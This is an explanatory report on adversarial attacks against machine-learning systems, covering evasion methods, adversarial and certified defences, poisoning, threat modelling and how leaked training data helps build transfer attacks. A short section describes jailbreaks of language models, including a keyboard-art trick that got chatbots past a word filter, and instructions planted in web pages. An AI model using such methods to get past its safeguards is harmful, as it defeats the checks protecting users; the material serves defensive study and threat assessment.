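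Real attackers often fool models without using mathematics, by methods that a test limited to tiny pixel changes would not cover. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some of them by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else.

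### Three ways to find the change

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the target's owner can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the target (white-box) | The parameters, or a program that contains them | The final input, and perhaps signs of the earlier theft |
| Repeated queries | Permission to send inputs and see the answers | A series of trial inputs, often very similar |
| Transfer from another model | A surrogate, and data or a model to build it from | Only the final input |

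The gradient attacks above are white-box attacks, which an attacker can run on their own computer as often as necessary. A company that ships its model inside an app or device may be giving every customer the means to do this.

A query attack can work from verdicts alone. Suppose the scanner's features can take any value, and the attacker knows that the scanner catches a file at (5,5) and passes an empty file at (0,0). The attacker tries the halfway point, (2.5,2.5), which passes. The scanner catches the next try, (3.75,3.75), but passes (3.125,3.125) and then (3.4375,3.4375). These four queries narrow the gap between the closest caught and passing points from 5 to about 0.3 in each feature, and each further query halves it.

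Some models also return a score. The attacker can then change one feature slightly, measure how much the score changes, and estimate the slope without knowing the parameters. Doing this for all 150,528 features of an image would take too many queries, so practical methods use searches that need fewer, for example in random directions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The owner can look for runs of near-identical inputs or limit the number of queries per account, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

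In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model and makes the adversarial example against it. If the surrogate's boundary is x + y = 6.8, a file lowered to (3.3,3.3) gets past both the surrogate and the real scanner. If the boundary is x + y = 7.6, a file lowered to (3.7,3.7) gets past the surrogate but not the scanner. The attacker can allow for errors in the surrogate's boundary by moving the file further than the surrogate requires, or by building several surrogates and finding a change that fools them all. Kurakin and colleagues say that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. They note that attackers can train the surrogate on the target's own dataset, which a leak would supply. An attacker without that data can send inputs to the target and train the surrogate on the answers, but this leaves the same trail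 of queries as a query attack.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it the right answers:

choose θ to minimise the sum, over all training examples (v, c), of the maximum of L(θ; v + δ, c) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum represents an attack on the current model, which the developers run on each batch of examples, usually as a few steps of projected gradient descent. They then update the parameters on the altered inputs with their correct labels, and repeat. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that this process takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

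Testers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the limit. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. On its eight original files, the scanner has a robust accuracy of 100% for l∞ limits below 1.5. Just above 1.5, the attacker can push (2,2) and (5,5) across the boundary, which lowers robust accuracy to 75%. It falls to 25% just above 2 and to zero above 2.5. Adversarial training couldn't improve the figure at 1.5, because an attacker could turn both (2,2) and (5,5) into (3.5,3.5), and a classifier can give that point only one label.

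Much of the published evidence comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two CIFAR datasets contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test and l∞ limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
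|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Largest model from Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The Swin-L figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed them on a sample of 1,000 images. The robust models in the table all date from 2024 or earlier, but their scores are still the highest. In 2018 the leading CIFAR-10 method reached 44.04%.

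The ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the table is only about one percentage point more accurate on clean images than the best robust one, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found larger average gaps when it compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The robust models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, depending on the test, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model reached 91.0%. For a company that rarely receives malicious inputs, the extra errors may do more harm than the attacks would.

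Larger models and more data improve both kinds of accuracy but require more computing. The 71.0% model has about a billion parameters, and its developers used more than a billion images and about 12 times as much computing as the previous best model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading CIFAR-10 model, estimated that reaching human robustness by adding computing power alone would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer. The estimate assumes the training methods of the time.

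Protection against one kind of change also carries over only partly to others. The 71.0% model was trained only against l∞ changes, and its robust accuracy under an l1 test was 46.7%. Reznik and colleagues dropped the size limit. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people about half the time on the pictures designed to divide it from another model, but that average follows from the design, since whenever one model in a pair agreed with people, the other did not. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So even robust models can differ from people about plainly recognisable pictures.

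### Defences that come with a proof

A robust accuracy of 71% means only that the attacks in the test failed on 71% of the images, and a better attack might lower that figure. Certified defences instead prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes three main methods for doing this.

Interval bound propagation follows a range of possible inputs through the model. If an attacker can move each of the scanner's features by up to 1, the file at (5,5) can have a sum anywhere from 8 to 12. Every sum in that range is above 7, so the scanner will catch every version of the file. In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer, and the method soon becomes too loose or requires too much computation.

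Another method limits how fast the model's score can change as the input changes. The maximum rate is called the Lipschitz constant. The scanner's score at (5,5) is 24, and it changes by at most 8√2 (about 11.3) per unit of l2 distance. The attacker must therefore move the file at least 24/11.3 = 2.12 to change the verdict, which matches the distance in the table above. For a deep network, developers can multiply the limits of the layers, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each give 1,024, which shrinks the guaranteed distance to almost nothing. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

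Randomised smoothing works with almost any model. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer is safe within an l2 distance of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. The bounds come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and each decision can take thousands of runs.

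Models with these proofs are much less accurate. The best LipNeXt model for ImageNet has 2 billion parameters and a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and it gives correct, certified answers on 41.2% of images at an l2 distance of 36/255. That distance is tiny. The l∞ tests permit changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 4/255, which produces an l2 distance about 43 times as large. A version trained for an l2 distance of 1 had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that distance. The largest adversarially trained model withstood the standard attacks on 70.4% of images at an l2 distance of 2, but without any proof.

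A certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same answer, but not that the answer is right. If an attacker has already lowered a malicious file to (3,3), the scanner classifies it as harmless and can certify that answer to a distance of 0.71. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate can't show whether an input has been attacked, and that attackers who can see certificates can use them to guide their search. Owners should therefore keep certificates away from untrusted users.

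### Language and multimodal models

Evasion also works against language models. It can get harmful text past a classifier that screens messages, or get an answer from a model that developers have trained to refuse. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* defines a jailbreak as an adversarial input that bypasses a model's safety mechanisms. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word slightly by following a gradient, and has to search among substitutions or rewrite the request.

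The input doesn't have to look innocent either, because the attacker is usually the one typing it. The model only has to interpret the request well enough to give a useful answer. Vassilev and colleagues mention chatbots that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the word was drawn with keyboard characters, which changed almost all of the text but kept the meaning.

Models that accept images are also open to the gradient attacks, because an attacker can change pixel values by small amounts. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training from the start on models that combine images and text, and reported robustness gains of about 20% on ImageNet and 30% on image captioning over the best earlier models. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) still describes combining robustness with good accuracy on unaltered inputs as an open problem.

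### Checking an evasion test

A test result means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Testers should report whether they had the model's parameters, its training data and the details of its defence, whether they saw scores or only final decisions, and how many queries they made. A model that withstands 1,000 queries from an attacker without its training data may fail against one who has it. If the training data could leak, the testers should have it too.

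They should also design attacks for the particular defence. If the scanner's developers replaced its score with a 0 or 1, the slopes would be zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack would fail, but the boundary would not have moved and a file at (3.4,3.4) would still pass. Researchers call this gradient masking, and defences can cause it by accident. One sign is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one, since an attacker with the parameters can do everything that an attacker without them can. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, compares the two in its preliminary checks.

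RobustBench's records show how much such attacks can matter:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Standard attacks | After further attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

In the second case, the testers added adversarial examples transferred from the model the defence was built on. MeanSparse lost first place on the leaderboard, although Bunzel still reported its higher score in 2026. RobustBench treats standard and adapted attacks as complementary. It also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the figure a reviewer should use.

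The limit on changes should be based on what a real attacker can do. For a malware scanner, the testers should alter real files, confirm that they still run and do their damage, and pass them through the whole system, including the step that computes the features. For a camera, they should print the object and photograph it from several angles. Reporting results for a range of limits also helps, because testing only one limit can miss a sudden drop like the scanner's fall from 75% to 25%.

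Robust accuracy is an average over inputs, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a malware scanner had a robust accuracy of 71% on malicious files and its failures were independent, an attacker with ten different pieces of malware would have about a 97% chance of being able to get at least one through.

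## Deciding which threat matters more for a given system

Few teams have the resources to defend equally against poisoning and evasion, and most systems are more vulnerable to one than the other. Differences between the two attacks affect where a team should focus.

| | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to add or change training data | Control of an input |
| When the attacker must act | Before a training run | After deployment, once for each attack |
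| Does the model change? | Yes | No |
| Inputs affected | Anything from one chosen input to all of them | Only those the attacker alters |
| How long it lasts | Often through later retraining, until developers remove the poison | One decision, though the method may keep working |
| How it shows | Lower accuracy, or nothing until a trigger appears | Wrong answers on particular inputs |
| How developers undo it | Find and delete the poison, then retrain, or restore an earlier model | Correct the decision, then change the model or the checks around it |

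Evasion has a timing advantage over poisoning. Someone who posts poisoned text online can't know whether a developer will collect it or what the finished model will learn from it, and may wait months to find out. An evader who can see the system's response learns at once whether an attack worked, and can try again.

Attackers can reuse an evasion method on inputs other than the one it was made for. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes an attack on the malware detector Cylance. The product contained a list that helped it recognise harmless files, and adding text from that list to malware let it evade detection. The same method could work on many files until the company changed the product.

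Retraining tends to hurt the evader more than the poisoner. If developers retrain the file scanner on new files, the boundary moves, and the scanner may catch an altered file that used to pass. But the false files at (8,8) shift the harmless average in every retraining until someone deletes them.

Either attack can look like an ordinary fault. One respondent to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, described a malware model that performed worse than its predecessor because a badly configured filter had left one family of malware over-represented in the training data. An attacker who flooded the dataset could have caused the same drop in accuracy.

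A backdoor is both kinds of threat, because the attacker plants it in training and its trigger appears in operation. Defenders can therefore stop it at either point. The attacker doesn't always have to supply the trigger. With the file-path trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the victim's own staff would supply it.

### Building a threat model

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what access they have and what harm they could do. A reviewer can build one in five steps:

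1. List every source of training data, including any pre-trained model, and everyone who can write to it.
2. List everyone who controls an input, directly or indirectly. An assistant that reads email takes input from anyone who sends a message.
3. State what each of these people may know about the data and the model, and whether they can see the system's answers. Note separately what they would know after a leak.
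4. Name the harm in terms of the system's job. "The bank pays a false invoice" is more useful than "accuracy falls".
5. Rank each combination of attacker, access and harm by how likely it is and how much it would cost.

To judge likelihood, the reviewer should ask whether the attacker has an easier way to do the same harm. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a medical scan so that a model changes a patient's diagnosis. A person with that much access to the hospital's systems could simply edit the patient's record.

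They also offer a formula for deciding whether robust training is worth the accuracy it costs. If every error costs the same, the loss of accuracy must be smaller than

A × p,

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel's robust ImageNet models lost 8.5 points on average, so robust training would do more harm than good.

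The result depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does. If it does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same reasoning allows a loss of about 8.7 points, and the gains and losses from robust training roughly balance. This estimate still favors robust training, because the formula leaves out the extra computing and assumes that a robust model handles attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones.

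### A vehicle recogniser and a language model

Suppose a military trains a model to identify vehicles in aerial photographs, using images that its own aircraft took and its own staff labelled. Suppose also that a company trains a language model on the open web and offers it to the public. The five steps give very different results for these two systems.

| Step | Vehicle recogniser | Language model |
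|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the training data | Cleared staff and contractors | Anyone who can post online, fine-tuning contractors, and users who rate answers |
| Who controls inputs | The enemy, by changing how its vehicles look | Every user, and the author of any page the model reads |
| What attackers know | Little about the model, and they can't query it | Much of the training data, and they can query the model freely |
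| Main harm | The model misses an enemy vehicle or mistakes a friendly one for an enemy | Harmful or slanted answers, or damaging commands if the model runs as an agent |
| Ranking | Evasion, then poisoning by an insider | Evasion, then poisoning by outsiders |

Evasion matters most for the recogniser because the enemy always controls part of what appears in the image. It can repaint its vehicles, cover them with nets or build decoys. But if it can't query the model, it has no direct way to find out which of these changes fools it. Leaked training images would let the enemy build a surrogate model and test the changes on that. They would also show which vehicles the military had photographed, from what angles, and which were missing. The enemy can already photograph its own vehicles, so it would have some data without a leak, but the leak could replace much of the information that queries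 would otherwise provide.

An outsider would find it hard to poison the recogniser. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' military models. He thinks a compromised engineer on the inside would have the best chance of success, but calls this the hardest and riskiest method. He also warns that the United States is itself vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets. A reviewer should therefore check that the recogniser's data are closed. If the developers started from a public pre-trained model, its makers and everyone who could write to its data belong on the list.

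For the language model, evasion comes first because it takes little effort and can be tried immediately. Any user can attempt a jailbreak, and anyone whose web page the model reads can try to plant instructions there. Many jailbreaks do limited damage, however. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of security flaws, one of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreak reports is that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session.

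Poisoning is less certain to work, but a single success could affect every user. It would matter most if the company tightly controlled what the model could read and do, but let outsiders contribute large amounts of fine-tuning data. A leak of the web data would matter much less than a leak of the recogniser's images, since attackers can collect most of that text themselves. A leak of the company's private fine-tuning data or filtering rules would matter more than a leak of the web data, because attackers can't download those.

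Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's software acquisition chief, drew a similar distinction in Breaking Defense's *'Poisoned' data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. She called every commercial language model that learns from the internet "poisoned", but did not think the Army's own data was. She was probably using the word loosely, to include misinformation that models absorb without anyone attacking them. She still worried more about the Army's battlefield models than about chatbots, because bad data could do much more harm on the battlefield.

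### The record of real incidents

A ranking based on access and harm can overstate attacks that nobody attempts, so a reviewer should compare it with actual attacks. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), an April memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four poisoning cases. The table below lists them alongside evasion cases from Vassilev and colleagues and from Raff and colleagues, who drew mainly on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

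| Case | Attack | What happened | Real attack or research? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Poisoning | Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot to post racist messages within 16 hours of its launch | Real | Hershkovitz |
| Pravda network | Poisoning | Pro-Kremlin sites gained more than 1,900 links across 44 language editions of Wikipedia | Real, but with an unclear effect on models | Hershkovitz |
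| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Poisoning | Researchers showed how outsiders could alter web-scale datasets | Research | Hershkovitz |
| Warfarin, 2018 | Poisoning | False records changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner for 75% of patients, by 93% on average | Research | Hershkovitz |
| ID.me, 2022 | Evasion | Prosecutors said a man in wigs got fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud | Real | Vassilev and colleagues |
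| Chinese tax office | Evasion | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | Real | Raff and colleagues |
| Proofpoint | Evasion | Researchers copied an email filter and used the copy to get past the original | Research | Vassilev and colleagues |

Tay is the table's only clear case of outsiders changing a deployed model's behaviour through its training. Hershkovitz also counts the Pravda network as a success, and notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warnings about its content. But a chatbot can find that content by searching the web while it answers, so this doesn't show that the network changed what any model had learned.

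The evasion cases involve real money, but the fraudsters who succeeded used wigs and deepfakes rather than small calculated changes to an image. The ATLAS cases that Vassilev and colleagues discuss, including Cylance and Proofpoint, were demonstrations by researchers and led to no known attacks.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, none of which involved a malicious outsider altering training data. They concluded that poisoning is unrealistic against an average company, while evasion by an attacker with partial or little knowledge is realistic. They based this conclusion on their own judgement of how likely the attacks are. They excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, which removed Tay from the sample. They made exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They considered robust models most useful where attackers have already stolen data or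 can take apart a copy of the product.

Surveys can reveal incidents that never became public. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 practitioners said that someone had got around their AI system at least once. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion reports concerned errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In the more detailed poisoning report, insiders at a partner company who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

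Practitioners still seem to worry more about poisoning than evasion. When asked about security problems, before any particular attack was mentioned, seven survey respondents named poisoning and three named evasion. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

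The systems that practitioners describe are more often open to evasion than to attacks on training data. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. About 35% described a system open to black-box evasion, and 4.1% described one open to white-box evasion. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access the training data, and 4.7% said that outsiders could access both the training data and the inputs, as a backdoor attack usually requires.

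Indirect poisoning is possible in many more cases. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had trained. These figures cover only the access that practitioners knew about, and many respondents skipped some questions.

### Simple tricks and hidden attacks

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers rarely use the methods researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of real incidents caused by adversarial examples. The phishing study in which attackers relied on simple image edits is also theirs.

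Their explanation is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Researchers usually measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of queries, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so fewer queries did not mean a faster attack. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Since then, AI models that write and run code have probably made the more technical attacks easier.

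Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam defences, for example, combine several layers of machine learning and other checks, and they don't respond instantly. A spammer has to get past every layer and may not learn which one stopped a message. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that network intrusion detectors are also hard to attack, because outsiders can't see their gradients and attackers can't change their features independently.

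This is a good reason to test simple tricks first, but it doesn't make evasion unlikely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, without computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove their claim about real attackers.

The record of known attacks is less reliable for poisoning, because a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses it. Hershkovitz reports that many leading detectors do only slightly better than chance when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. Outsiders who find a problem may also have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 36% of the AI companies it examined had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Only six of the 264 companies explicitly accepted reports of data poisoning, and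 four accepted reports of adversarial examples.

The lack of known cases may also mean that few people are attempting poisoning. Criminals who poison a model for money need it to do something profitable, which a victim may eventually notice. If such attacks were common and successful, more would probably have come to light. But a state that plants a backdoor for use in a war has good reason to leave it dormant until then, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence against that threat. The military should therefore keep insider poisoning on the list of threats to its vehicle recogniser, while a shop with a simple chatbot can reasonably spend most of its effort guarding against malicious inputs.

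## Why knowing the training data helps attack the deployed model

In November 2018, officials from the US Army, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency warned about the quality and security of the data behind military AI. Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* says that an adversary who knows which dataset a system trains on has at least a head start in deceiving it. Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, said, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." He expected an adversary to learn the system's likely blind spots from the data. The article notes that organisations share many datasets widely because good data is scarce, so an adversary may not need to steal them.

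Sadler offered no experiment, but the way to turn training data into an attack is well understood. How much the data helps depends on what else the attacker knows and how easily they could have found similar data.

### From stolen data to a working attack

1. The attacker obtains the training data, or part of it.
2. They train a surrogate on most of it and use the rest to check that the surrogate is accurate.
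3. They attack the surrogate using its gradients, with full access to its parameters and as many attempts as they like.
4. They keep the altered inputs that fool the surrogate by a wide margin, or that fool several surrogates.
5. They send those inputs to the target.

As in any transfer attack, the owner of the target can see only the last step.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker's knowledge as four things, κ = (D, X, f, w).

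| Symbol | What the attacker may know | For the file scanner |
|---|---|---|
| D | The training data | The eight labelled files |
| X | The features | The two counts, x and y |
| f | The learning algorithm and the loss it minimises | Average each class, then pick the nearer average |
| w | The parameters that training produced | (1.5, 1.5) and (5.5, 5.5) |

A white-box attacker knows the training data D, the feature set X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. In the black-box attacks that Demontis and colleagues study, the attacker knows only X, can't query the target, and has to find substitutes for the rest. They write this as (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), where a hat marks a substitute. If the training data leaks, the attacker can use the real D instead of D̂.

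Training computes the parameters w from the data D, the features X and the algorithm f, so an attacker who knows all three can repeat it. This gives the exact parameters for the scanner and a very similar model for a neural network.

The algorithm is often the easiest part of a deployed model for an attacker to learn. According to MITRE ATLAS, organisations often train an open-source architecture on additional private data, and an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic copy of the model. The private data may be the main part of such a system that is still secret.

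The features can be harder to learn. An image model usually takes pixels, but someone who steals a malware scanner's raw training files still has to work out which features the scanner computes from them. If the stolen dataset also contains the computed features, the attacker gets both D and X. Knowing the features helps an attacker even without the data. PromptRiskDB's *Datasets*, a copy of an ATLAS entry, describes a test in which Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detection models without white-box access. They knew its features, and most of their altered malware files evaded it.

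### The scanner with and without the leak

With the eight leaked files, the attacker recovers the boundary x + y = 7 and knows that the malicious file at (5,5) must move just past (3.5,3.5). Without them, the attacker might gather other files from roughly the same regions, with harmless ones at (2,1), (3,1), (2,2) and (3,2), and malicious ones at (5,6), (6,6), (5,7) and (6,7). The attacker then trains a surrogate on these files with the same averaging rule.

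| | Leaked files | Gathered files |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless average | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Malicious average | (5.5, 5.5) | (5.5, 6.5) |
| Surrogate's boundary | x + y = 7 | 3x + 5y = 32 |
| Smallest change takes (5,5) to | (3.5, 3.5) | (4.29, 3.82) |
| Length of that change | 2.12 | 1.37 |
| x + y after the change | 7, on the real boundary | 8.12, still caught |

The second attack fails, although its direction is nearly right. The shortest route to the surrogate's boundary runs along (3,5), and the shortest route to the target's runs along (1,1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.97, where 1 would mean the same direction. If the attacker kept going the same way, the file would reach the real boundary at about (3.88, 3.13), after a change of 2.19. That is only 3% longer than the shortest change that would reach it, but about 1.6 times as long as the change needed to reach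 the surrogate's boundary.

The attacker can't work out that factor of 1.6 from the surrogate, but could learn it from the leaked files or a few queries. They could also guess and overshoot, for example by doubling the change, which would move the file to (3.59, 2.65), where it passes. But in real malware each extra change risks breaking the program, and an attacker who can't see the verdict doesn't know whether doubling is enough.

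For this reason, Demontis and colleagues recommend overshooting the surrogate's decision boundary. Their attacks use the whole permitted change to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its wrong answer.

### Gradient alignment

The cosine in the example is the measure that Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. They compare the slopes of the surrogate's loss, ∇ℓ̂, with those of the target's loss, ∇ℓ, both taken with respect to the input:

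R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖).

If the attacker makes the best change of length ε against the surrogate, and the target's loss is close to a straight line over that distance, the target's loss rises by about

ε × ‖∇ℓ‖ × R.

A white-box attacker would achieve ε × ‖∇ℓ‖, so R is the share of the white-box effect that remains after the transfer. In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define a similar ratio for any kind of model, and for the scanner it is also 0.97. They prove that when attacks transfer well between two models, a simple layer added to one can reproduce the other's outputs well, and that the converse also holds. So a public model that adapts easily to the target's task may also make a good surrogate.

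The formula shows why the attack on the scanner failed. The target's score at (5,5) is 24 and its gradient has size 11.3, so a change of 1.37 lowers the score by 1.37 × 11.3 × 0.97, or about 15. That leaves a score of 9, which the scanner still classifies as malicious. Even a perfectly aligned change of the same length would have lowered the score by only 15.5. The surrogate's boundary was in the wrong place, an error that alignment doesn't measure. So a team that wants to know what a leak would give an attacker should measure successful attacks as well as alignment.

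Two other quantities matter in this analysis. One is the size of the target's own gradient, since a model with a large gradient is vulnerable whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The other is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample from the same source. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate's training sample that doesn't affect the target.

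Demontis and colleagues tested this on models that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, made no queries, and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. Attacks built on better-aligned surrogates came closer to white-box results. Simple surrogates generally worked better than complex ones, and they did about as well when trained on only 1,180 images, a fifth as many. Tests on Android malware, in which the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none, gave broadly the same results.

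The attacks transferred even though the surrogates were trained without any of the target's training images. This weakens the officials' claim as it applies to data that outsiders can easily collect.

Leaked training data should help an attacker more when the target is a complex model whose behaviour depends heavily on its particular training sample. Training the surrogate on that same sample removes one reason for the two models to differ. This follows from the theory, but the experiments didn't test it, because the surrogate and the target were always trained on different images.

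### Weaknesses that come from the data

Alignment predicts when an attack will transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models align. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to patterns in the data that predict the label well but mean nothing to people, and that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Ordinary training uses any pattern that lowers the loss, so two models trained on similar data learn many of the same brittle patterns. An input that reverses them for one model therefore tends to reverse them for the other.

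Let g(v) be the strength of a pattern in input v, and let the label c be +1 or −1. The pattern is useful if c × g(v) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Suppose a pattern averages 0.5 in malicious files (c = +1) and −0.5 in harmless ones (c = −1), and an attacker can shift it by 0.8. The attack lowers the average of c × g(v) from 0.5 to −0.3, so the pattern now indicates the wrong class.

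To show that real datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that an ordinary model assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled them to match. An image might look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat" and a faint pattern that led the model to classify it as a cat. They trained new models on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

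| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with new classes chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with each class always moved to the same new class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing because everything a person can see in those images points to the wrong answer. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version, the visible pattern correlates slightly with the new labels, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy.

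Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images altered using a ResNet-50 model. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from those images. We would expect this if the networks learn the same patterns, though five types is a small sample.

If this argument is right, the model's weaknesses come from patterns in its training data, and whoever has the dataset has those patterns. The argument also implies that a leak has limited value, because the patterns belong to the population the data came from. An attacker who collects a fresh sample from that population should find many of the same ones.

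### Objections to the shared-pattern account

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other models, and a new model trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that brittle patterns are therefore not the only cause of adversarial examples. But the result fits their explanation of transfer, because the examples that lacked useful patterns also failed to transfer.

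The training method poses a more serious problem for an attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted brittle patterns from models trained on labelled images and tried to use them with three methods that learn without labels. One of these, contrastive learning, trains a model to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. The researchers scored how useful each set of patterns was relative to the full images, with 1 meaning equally useful. On CIFAR-10, the brittle patterns' worst score across all the methods was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for patterns from a robust model. The researchers conclude that brittle patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

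Their transfer tests support this, since adversarial examples transferred easily between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a model trained with labels and a contrastive one with the same architecture. An attacker who has the right data but trains the surrogate by a different method from the target's may therefore produce a weak attack. This makes the training method worth keeping secret, perhaps more so than the architecture.

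Two papers attribute adversarial examples partly to how a model represents patterns. A network often represents more patterns than it has dimensions, so the patterns overlap and a change to one disturbs others. Researchers call this superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and an image classifier, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. In the synthetic tests of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the share of attacks on one model that also fooled a second rose from 5% to 98% as the two models arranged their patterns more similarly.

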